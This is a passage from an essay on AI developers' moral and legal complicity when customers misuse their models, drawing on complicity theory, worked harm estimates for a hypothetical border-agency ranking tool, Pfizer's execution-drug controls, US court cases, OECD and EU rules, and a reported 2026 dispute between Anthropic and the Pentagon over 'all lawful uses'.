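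Complicity in this sense only means that you have a case to answer. How much blame you deserve depends on four things, according to Lepora and Goodin: how bad the wrong is, how responsible you are for your contribution, how much you contributed, and how far you share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short guide to the book, writes this as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

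Responsibility appears in both halves of the formula, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint gets no blame. A seller who cares only about money can still deserve a lot of blame, because shared purpose appears in only one half. The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. As written, sharing the purpose of a petty theft adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre, unless we score purposes by how bad they are.

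To assess the size of a contribution, Lepora and Goodin consider how likely it was, in advance, that the wrong would depend on it, how many other people's decisions came between it and the wrong, whether it set off something irreversible, and whether the contributor helped to make the plan or only followed it.

### Both stages of the border agency's tool

If the agency uses the model only to translate papers, it is hard to see what wrong the developer could be complicit in. If a mistranslation gets someone detained, the developer may be to blame for a bad product, but it hasn't helped anybody else do wrong. If the agency were persecuting people, however, the developer would be helping it do wrong, because a good translator would make the persecution more efficient.

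The ranking is a serious wrong, because the agency detains people over a score that they can't challenge. At first the developer doesn't know about it. Lepora and Goodin excuse ignorance completely only when the person could not have found out. Otherwise they ask whether she should have put in the time and effort to do so. The developer in the example accepted terms under which it saw none of the traffic. If it also never asked the analytics firm to report a change of use, its ignorance is only a partial excuse, because it could easily have asked before signing a contract with a firm that sells to governments. If it keeps supplying the model after a newspaper reports the ranking, it does so knowingly and no longer has this excuse.

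The developer's model reads and scores every file, which is a large contribution. But the analytics firm designed the upgrade, and an officer makes a decision before anyone is sent to a cell, so the developer's contribution is smaller in those respects. The developer probably doesn't share the agency's purpose either, which reduces its blame but doesn't remove it.

On Kutz's view, the developer looks more like the careless gun dealer as long as it sells through two other firms and none of its staff think about the agency. But if it sends engineers to make the ranking more accurate, it is doing its part in a shared project and becomes accountable for the detentions along with the agency. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* draws a similar contrast. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm may contribute to later harm, but consultants who customise and install a biometric database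 so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong.

The two accounts disagree most about a seller who learns from the news that buyers are misusing the product, but doesn't care and keeps selling. Lepora and Goodin can easily blame the seller. Kutz would first have to show that the sale amounted to participation in the buyers' wrongdoing, so Lepora and Goodin's account fits the case of sellers better. Neither account settles legal liability, because courts have their own tests for what an accomplice must know or intend.

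### Cars and tanks

AI companies that sell to armed forces have their own views on where their responsibility ends. Bowne, an American military lawyer, studied these companies for a doctoral thesis on how the Pentagon could attract more commercial AI firms. He invited 370 firms to take a survey, which 111 completed, and then interviewed people at 15 of those 111. Eleven of the interviewees were top executives, including seven chief executives.

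Nearly all the interviewees discussed ethics, but none called military use an absolute deal-breaker. Several distinguished dual-use technology from technology made specifically for combat. An interviewee at a large firm said the firm would probably not supply things "of a uniquely military capability". Supplying the Pentagon with cars was fine, but "If they're asking us to produce tanks, that's probably a different thing." The firm would also sell translation, computer vision and rugged hardware, and would leave it to the Pentagon whether to put the hardware on a drone and add a vision model ("that's up to you").

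One person put it this way, but many firms were willing to go further. Most interviewees would accept a contract that could lead to lethal use, though several at start-ups would not, even with a human in control. In the survey, about 65% of firms were comfortable with lethal use of their product, 11% were not, and the rest were neutral.

Those figures probably overstate how relaxed the industry was. About three-quarters of the firms had already worked for the Pentagon, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from it. Firms that object to military work had less reason to fill in a survey about military contracts. Bowne warned against generalising from his sample. He also finished the thesis in February 2023, before frontier developers sold models to defence agencies on today's scale.

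The distinction between cars and tanks is sensible for a company that builds hardware, because a tank has little use outside war and someone who designs one has helped to plan for war. But the distinction depends only on what the company makes, and under the theories of complicity, what the company knows also matters. If the firm knows that its vision software will guide strikes on people who have done nothing to deserve them, "that's up to you" is no better an excuse than Miriam's "I only work in the lab".

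The line is even less helpful for general-purpose AI, because a developer can supply an army, a police force and a border agency without building a tank. The ranking tool isn't military. Some interviewees also said they were considering how other customers would react. That is a good business reason for drawing a line, but it doesn't show that the line is in the right place.

### "Someone else will sell it"

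Suppose the developer learns about the ranking and considers cutting the agency off. A sales manager objects that a rival will take the contract. This is a serious argument, and some invented numbers make it easier to judge.

If the developer sells, the tool will cause 100 units of harm. If it refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will supply a weaker model that causes 80 units, and a 10% chance that the agency will give up the ranking and cause none. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.9 × 80 = 72 units, so refusing prevents an expected 100 − 72 = 28 units.

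A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, counts only the 28, because the developer can't prevent the other 72 by refusing to sell. On this view, the developer should sell if refusing would sacrifice more than 28 units of good.

But the sales manager has to treat benefits the same way. Suppose the tool would also do 60 units of good by catching forged papers and shortening the queue, and the rival's tool would do 80% as much, or 48. After a refusal, the expected good is 0.9 × 48 = 43.2, so refusing loses 16.8. The developer should still refuse, because refusing prevents 28 units of harm. Since the rival's tool does 80% as much harm and 80% as much good, refusing prevents 28% of the harm and loses 28% of the good, whatever the totals are. The rival makes the decision matter less, but it can't make a harmful sale beneficial. To show that the sale is beneficial, the developer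 has to point to some good that only it would do, such as spending the profits on safety research.

The developer could also argue that the rival's tool would be worse. Much of the harm from a ranking tool comes from its mistakes, and a weaker model may make more of them. If the rival's tool would cause more than about 111 units of harm, refusing would do more harm than selling, since 90% of 111 is about 100. A developer with better safeguards may be right, but it should then be able to show that they work for this agency, through a sales channel that lets it see how the tool is used.

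The 90% estimate also needs evidence, because a company hoping to keep a contract would like to believe it. At 50%, refusing would prevent 60. The probability also depends on what other developers do. If only three companies could supply the tool and each sells because it expects the others to, the agency gets its ranking. This is the last-lawyer problem in reverse, since each company assumes that another will do the harm. If all three refused, they would prevent all 100.

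Kutz doesn't discount blame in this way. If the developer has knowingly joined the agency's project, it is accountable for all 100 units they cause together, even though a rival was willing to sell. Similarly, a getaway driver can't say that he answers for only 28% of a robbery because the gang had another driver in mind. He may still be less to blame than the person who shot the guard, but that is because of what each of them did.

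The legal philosopher John Gardner was puzzled by the idea that people can be implicated in wrongs that will happen anyway, and asked, "How do my hands get dirty if the wrongdoing is out of my hands?" Kutz replies that joining a project expresses what a person is willing to be part of, even if the others could have managed without them.

Lepora and Goodin take a position in between. They judge a contribution by what people could have expected beforehand, so a back-up assassin contributes to a murder even if the first assassin's shot is enough. But they think a contribution counts for more if the wrong is more likely to depend on it. In the example, there is a 10% chance that refusing would prevent all 100 units and a 90% chance that it would prevent 20, so the expected number prevented is again 10 + 18 = 28. The developer's blame depends on this figure, but also on what it knew, how close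 it was to the harm and whether it helped to plan the ranking. If it shares the agency's purpose, the existence of a rival doesn't reduce the blame for that.

A developer deciding whether to refuse has good reason to use the 28, because it wants to know what refusing would achieve. But the traveller wants to know why the developer helped to detain her. "Somebody else would have" is a poor answer, because the developer did help.

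### Harmful sales that the developer could drop

A developer might instead justify the product as a whole to the traveller by saying that its model does far more good than harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 999 of its 1,000 customers each produce 10 units of good and the last one produces 500 units of harm. The net good is 9,990 − 500 = 9,490 units, so the product is well worth selling.

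But if the developer can drop the harmful customer and keep the rest, the total rises to 9,990. The good that the other 999 do is a reason to sell to them, but not to the harmful customer, because they would do the same good without that sale. Even a strict consequentialist should agree, since she compares an action with the available alternatives, and here the developer can refuse one customer without going out of business.

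The average benefit of a developer's sales can justify a harmful one when the developer can't tell it apart from the others. Suppose there are 1,000 customers, each costs 1 unit to review, and one will do 500 units of harm. Reviewing them all would cost more than the harm it prevented, so the developer would do better to sell to everyone and accept the harm, as we accept a medicine that helps most patients and injures a few whom doctors can't identify in advance. This is a good defence of selling to thousands of furniture shops without investigating them.

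It is a weaker defence of selling to the border agency, because the developer doesn't have to review everyone. If only 20 customers have the power to detain people, it can review those at 5 units each, for a total of 100. If the review finds the harmful customer among them, dropping that customer prevents 500 units of harm, or 140 (28% of 500) if a rival is waiting, as in the earlier example. Both figures are higher than the 100 units spent on review. These sums leave out the power a seller gains by reviewing its customers, a real drawback that could change the answer in a close case.

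Sometimes the customer ties the sales together. The agency might insist on buying both translation and ranking or neither, so the developer has to weigh the good the translation does against the harm of the ranking. An any-lawful-use clause has much the same effect, because the developer can't withdraw a single lawful use. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up the choice permanently, since it can't take them back from one user. In each case the developer agreed to make the sales inseparable, so it should justify that decision too.

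Lepora and Goodin would still count the harm of a sale that is worth making overall. They had humanitarian work in mind, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. Supplying him may be right, but they think the agency should admit that it is helping him rather than say that its good intentions mean it has no part in his wrongdoing. A developer that sells to the border agency for the sake of the translation tool should likewise admit that it is contributing to the detentions.

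### How Pfizer restricted execution drugs

Drug companies have faced a separable use of this kind. Hospitals use midazolam to sedate patients and potassium chloride to treat dangerously low potassium, and American prisons have used both in executions. Pfizer (2016) announced that it would sell seven such drugs only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for prescribed patient care. Pfizer promised to monitor distribution and designed the system to keep the drugs immediately available to patients.

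Distributors had good reason to comply, because one that broke the rules could face a claim for breach of contract and lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine, Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center said in Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. More than 20 American and European drugmakers had already blocked the use of their products in executions, according to GBH's *Pfizer to Stop Selling Drugs for Use in Lethal Injections* (2016), and Pfizer was the last open-market source. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of Pfizer's controls from the effect of other drugmakers' controls.

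Together, the restrictions made execution drugs hard to get. In 2015, Ohio said it would delay all executions until at least 2017 because it couldn't get the drugs. Other sellers did not always step in. Alabama asked about 30 compounding pharmacies, which mix their own medicines, and every one refused, the Death Penalty Information Center reported in August 2016.

But states kept looking for execution drugs. An Oklahoma official admitted in 2018 that he had phoned pharmacies "on the Indian subcontinent" and dealt with people he called "seedy", according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. Even before Pfizer moved to block the use of its drugs in executions, Utah had approved firing squads and Tennessee the electric chair in case the drugs ran out, according to Associated Press' *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal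 injections* (2016).

States also hid their suppliers. Dunham told The Intercept that secrecy laws had kept manufacturers from learning how prisons got their drugs (*Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, 2016). In November 2017, Nebraska announced that it would execute Jose Sandoval with four drugs but did not reveal where it had bought them. Pfizer or its subsidiary Hospira had made three of them. Pfizer could only demand their return, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). The following August, Nebraska executed another prisoner, Carey Dean Moore. The Death Penalty Information Center found that a pharmacy had supplied the drugs in breach of manufacturers' policies.

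The replacement drugs may also have been worse. Members of the US Senate later wrote to federal regulators that prisons were obtaining unsafe and unregulated drugs, and that these had contributed to botched executions. If they were right, some prisoners suffered more because reputable companies refused to sell. A consequentialist would have to weigh that suffering against the executions that states delayed or never carried out. Lethal injection continued. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Indiana executed Weisheit in November 2026, after his lawyers and a group of state lawmakers asked for a pause over concerns about the drug supplier.

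Pfizer justified its policy by saying that it made its products to "enhance and save the lives" of patients and strongly objected to their use in killing people. This reason doesn't depend on executions stopping, so it holds even if every state finds another supplier. The policy also took nothing from patients that Pfizer meant them to have.

An AI developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas Pfizer couldn't disable drugs that a prison already had. But Pfizer knew which buyers to worry about, and Nebraska had to announce which drugs it would use before it could execute anyone. The border agency can start ranking travellers without announcing it, so the developer may serve the agency for months without knowing about that use.

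## What does the law require suppliers to know and ask?

Pfizer restricted its execution drugs without a court order. If the AI developer instead kept supplying the border agency after a newspaper reported the ranking, and a detained traveller sued in the United States, she would probably lose, even if the agency had detained her illegally. The developer has greater responsibilities under international standards, but the traveller can't enforce them in court.

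### Accomplices and ordinary sellers

American law can hold a supplier liable for "aiding and abetting" someone else's wrong. Judges have to distinguish accomplices from people who merely sold something useful, and two older cases show who counts as an accomplice.

Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. Customers made their cheques out to her, and her records showed money coming in but none going out to suppliers. When Welch killed a man during a break-in, a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, though she wasn't there and may have known nothing about it. Her steady help had made his burglaries profitable, and burglary carries a foreseeable risk of violence.

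In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine as usual. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it, but it still gave him special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more.

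The companies sued in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court case, had done much less. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives an attack substantial help. The relatives alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS posts.

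The Court unanimously threw out the suit. ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and the relatives did not allege that it had planned the attack on them. At most, the companies "stood back and watched". The relatives could not identify a duty to cut off customers after discovering misuse, although the Court accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations. If knowledge alone were enough for liability, a phone company might be liable for drug deals that its customers arranged by phone.

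The U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility that a seller of routine services might be liable if it provided them in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something dangerous enough. The more direct and unusual the help, the less proof of intent a court needs.

A developer that sells on standard terms and learns that one customer is running a fraud would therefore probably not become an accomplice just by leaving the account open. The risk of liability would be greater if it gave the fraudster a special version of the model or sent engineers to help. A court would also have to decide how far a model resembles a phone line. In *Taamneh*, the Court described the recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" infrastructure that matched any content with any interested user. A model that reads a traveller's file and writes the score performs more of the customer's task, and the ruling doesn't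 settle whether that difference matters.

Accomplice liability also requires a legal wrong. If the law allows the agency to detain travellers based on a score, the developer can't be aiding and abetting, however much the travellers suffer, but it could still be morally complicit.

### Mexico's suit against the gunmakers

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over the weapons that reach its drug cartels. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains, Congress had shielded the gun industry from most suits over criminals' misuse of guns, with an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico tried to use the exception by arguing that the manufacturers had aided dealers' illegal sales to traffickers.

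The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. In the opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale or named the rogue dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers treated every dealer alike. They could have done more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply, but the law rarely treats a failure to act as aiding and abetting. A plaintiff who accuses a company of assisting a whole class of crimes has to show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

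This reasoning protects a developer that knows only that some of its cloud partners' customers must be breaking the law. It gives less protection once the developer can name the agency, the tool and the people in the cells. The traveller would then have the specific facts that Mexico lacked, but she would still have to show that the developer took part in the wrong rather than merely failed to stop it.

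She could also sue for ordinary negligence, an option Mexico didn't have because the gun industry's shield blocks most such claims. Senator Dianne Feinstein complained during the debate over the shield that "no other industry in America" had such an immunity, and AI developers don't have one. Negligence doesn't require a shared purpose, so if you lend your car to a friend who is visibly drunk, you may be liable for the crash even though you hoped he would get home safely. It is uncertain how far courts would extend this to a company that rents out a model, especially when a government officer makes the final decision.

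### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations against Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, were much closer to the facts about Hamilton and Direct Sales. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, said that Cisco had designed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield for the Chinese authorities, and that the authorities had used it to identify, arrest and torture them. According to the complaint, Cisco's marketing materials promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California kept upgrading it. These allegations have not been proved at trial and now probably never will be.

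The U.S. Supreme Court ended *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) on 23 June without deciding whether Cisco had helped the torturers. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that Congress should decide who can sue, and that such suits interfere with foreign policy. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this law doesn't cover people who only assist torture.

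Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Court had closed the courts to almost everyone with a claim under international law. The practical change is large because many plaintiffs had obtained settlements under the 1789 statute, some worth millions of dollars, though few had won final judgments. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes such suits as a significant risk for multinational companies until that decision.

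Under these two statutes, a developer that learns foreign police are torturing people they found with its model now faces little risk of liability to the victims, even if it built the system to order. The antiterrorism law in *Taamneh*, export controls and ordinary state law still apply, and Congress could create a new right to sue. The developer also can't treat the decision as approval of what Cisco allegedly did, because the Court didn't rule on that conduct.

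### Do these rules reward not looking?

The law to some extent rewards suppliers for knowing less about their customers. The social media companies benefited from treating ISIS with the same indifference as every other user, and the gunmakers benefited from having distributors between them and the dealers. An AI developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to sell through a cloud service that shares no customer data with the developer, as is now the case with Amazon's Bedrock, than to read the traffic and discover misuse.

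But a developer gains less legal protection from not investigating its customers than it might seem. The companies in *Taamneh* won even on the assumption that they knew ISIS was using their platforms, so knowledge alone did not make them liable. A developer that finds abuse and ends the contract takes little legal risk by having investigated. It takes a larger risk if it finds abuse and keeps the customer, particularly if it continues to give tailored help.

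Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company "knows" a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. That test would cover a sales manager who suspects the agency is ranking travellers and tells his staff not to ask. Because it wouldn't cover a manager who never thought about the agency, these rules still give companies little reason to start asking.

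Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson gave a reason for leaving this gap in Mexico's case, writing that Congress wanted legislatures rather than courts to decide which precautions gun companies must take. The same approach may suit AI, but it would require someone other than the courts to write the rules.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, meaning continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm to people's rights linked to their business. The principles create no new duties under international law, but other standards have adopted their approach. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, applies a matching framework to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). What a company should do depends on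 how it is connected to the harm.

A developer causes harm if its own conduct is enough to produce it, for instance if its model leaks one user's medical notes to another. The developer should stop the leak and compensate or otherwise help the people affected.

A developer contributes to harm if its conduct and someone else's together cause it, or if the developer encourages someone else to do harm or makes it easier for them. The OECD adds that the contribution must be substantial. A developer that contributes to harm should stop doing so, use its influence over the customer to reduce any remaining harm, and help repair the damage in proportion to its contribution.

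Under the Guiding Principles, a developer is directly linked to harm if a business partner does harm connected with the developer's product and the developer hasn't contributed to it. The developer doesn't owe the victims a remedy, but it should still press the partner to stop. For example, a developer that reads about the ranking in a newspaper has to act. This is the clearest difference from *Taamneh*, where the Court found no duty to act against customers who misused the service.

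The developer's connection to the ranking might begin as a direct link, because the analytics firm added the ranking without telling the developer. But the OECD warns that a company may come to contribute to the harm if it keeps doing business with a harmful partner and takes no steps to reduce the risk.

The official commentary on the Guiding Principles also rejects a common justification for a product as a whole, that a company's good works offset a failure to respect human rights elsewhere in its operations. A developer therefore can't cite the patients its model helps to justify the model's role in detaining travellers.

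They also ask companies to be ready to explain publicly how they deal with their effects on human rights, especially when the people affected raise concerns. A company whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally. Its explanation should give outsiders enough information to judge its response to the particular harm, although it may leave out legitimate commercial secrets and information that would endanger people. This is close to a case-level justification, but the company need only explain what it did about the harm, not why it accepted the customer.

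### What the OECD adds for AI

In an OECD example, whether the seller has contributed to harm depends on the customer. A company builds a system that watches workers through cameras, emails and laptops. A warehouse operator buys it and uses it to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to be harmful, the safeguards were weak, and the buyer's track record made abuse more likely. In a second version, a university gets the same system for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller hasn't contributed to that harm, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it cause for concern.

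So a developer has to ask who the buyer is and what the buyer wants, but it doesn't have to investigate every buyer. The OECD suggests using criteria to flag high-risk sales for further checks before approval, without delaying the rest. Its examples of high-risk uses include law enforcement and border control, so a reviewer would check the border agency's order but not the furniture shop's. A developer might also consider declining to work with users who pose a significant risk of misuse.

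If a customer is already doing harm, the OECD generally prefers that the developer stay and push for improvement, as long as improvement is realistic. The developer can threaten to leave, or withhold updates and technical support. It should end the relationship only as a last resort, when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or aren't feasible, or when the harm is too severe for it to stay.

Like the Guiding Principles, the guidance expects companies to communicate what they do about harm, and makes this one of its six steps. It is less firm about decisions to keep a harmful customer, saying that if a company can't end the relationship, it "may" be in the company's interest to explain publicly why it is staying. A developer could therefore report what it had done about the ranking without explaining why it still supplied the agency.

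The guidance is also voluntary, although the OECD says all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies and can offer mediation but can't order a company to pay. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, was disappointed that the final text didn't identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. This omission matters less for choosing customers, because the text lists border control, policing and the other uses a developer would most need to check.

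### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to document the tasks they intend the model to perform, their usage policy and how they distribute the model. They must share much of this with firms that build on the model and give regulators the full record on request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches.

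Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. On its documentation form, they list either the model's intended uses or the uses they restrict or prohibit. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the code mentions limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce these risks. None of this requires a developer to explain why it supplied a particular agency, and the developer can keep most of the record from the public.

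The Act addresses particular uses further down the supply chain. If the border agency were in the EU, a tool that assessed the risk posed by each traveller would count as high-risk. The translation tool might not, because the Act's preamble lists translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work. The analytics firm would have to manage the ranking tool's risks and design it so that officers could oversee it properly. The agency would have to assess the tool's effect on people's rights, and a traveller could ask the agency, but not the developer, to explain the tool's role in its decision.

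Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems, including those for border control, and until 2 August 2028 for others. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover many of the sales people most want developers to justify.

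Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers releasing a new frontier model to publish its intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

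The words "generally applicable" leave a large gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for selected government customers, and a restriction they lift for one agency is still generally applicable to everyone else. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could comply fully without disclosing what the Pentagon may do with its model.

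### Export controls and the June 2026 order

Under American export controls, the government decides whether companies may supply some customers. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled product or technology to a particular country, a named organisation or a buyer who plans a forbidden use. The company then has to justify the individual sale to officials in private, by saying who the customer is and what the customer will do with the product.

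These rules address deliberate ignorance more directly than the accomplice cases do. In its guidance, Commerce tells exporters to look for red flags, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A company has to inquire further only if it sees one, but it may not "self-blind" by discouraging customers from telling it what they plan to do. A similar rule for sensitive domestic sales would remove much of the incentive to avoid finding out, while adding little work for companies whose customers raise no suspicion.

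In June 2026 a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

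For 19 days, Anthropic's own judgement about who should have those models hardly mattered. A good argument for leaving such decisions to a government is that it answers to voters and has intelligence about hostile buyers that no company can match. But voters need to know what the government decided and why. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government had taken over part of the developer's choice without explaining it any better to the public.

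A government's permission is also a weaker justification for selling than a ban is for refusing to sell, because a developer with a licence, or any other legal right to sell, can still choose not to. If Commerce forbids a sale, the developer can tell the customer it had no choice.

### Which reasons each source asks for

| Source | Level of justification | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| American accomplice law | None in advance; a court examines the particular case afterwards | A court, if a victim can sue |
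| UN Guiding Principles | Case level for the response to a particular harm | The public, especially the people affected |
| OECD guidance | Category level for most sales, case level for high-risk ones | The company itself before a sale; outsiders for its response to harm |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Product level for systemic risks; usage rules without reasons | Regulators and firms that build on the model |
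| SB 53 | Product level for catastrophic risks; general usage rules without reasons | The public |
| Export controls | Category level for lists of countries and buyers, case level for licences | Government officials |
| June 2026 order | Product level, before release | Government officials |

The binding laws that make developers publish something mostly cover the model and its general rules. Some binding laws, such as export licensing rules, do require reasons for an individual sale, but developers give them to officials in private. The traveller wants a public account of how the developer dealt with this agency and this use, and only the voluntary standards come close to recommending one.

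## May a developer refuse a government a lawful use?

Export controls let a government forbid a sale that a developer wants to make. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead demanded that Anthropic permit uses the company had forbidden, and punished it for refusing. Two federal courts have since ruled on the punishment, but neither on whether Anthropic was right to refuse.

### How the dispute unfolded

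American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through Palantir. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills its targets without a person making the decision. The policy permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations.

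In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

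Six days earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, later wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude in that operation.

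Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

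Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

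### What Anthropic's rivals signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban and published some of the wording. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, then lists limits. The Pentagon may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

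OpenAI's weapons limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't widen its permission by relaxing them later. The contract cites a 2023 Pentagon directive by its date, which supports this, but that directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

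He may have been too harsh. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. OpenAI accepted looser wording and says it kept its own safety systems and security-cleared staff in place. If that is accurate, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach, although it has promised to object to fewer uses.

Other developers reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose". The deal reportedly states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google can therefore say it objected to these uses, but it is unclear what it could do if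 they happened. Anthropic's contracts are not public either, as The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* notes, so outsiders can't compare the full terms.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases. The clause would require companies selling AI to license it for any lawful government purpose, and would bar their models from refusing tasks on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. GSA extended the public comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of that spring's update to its main purchasing contract, so it was still a draft at that point.

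The GSA's draft clause matters more than the Pentagon's for a case like the border agency's. If an American border agency bought Claude under it, and the law allowed the agency to rank travellers, Anthropic's ban on using Claude for detention decisions would not stop the agency from doing so. A developer that wanted to prevent this use would have to give up the whole contract, including the translation tool.

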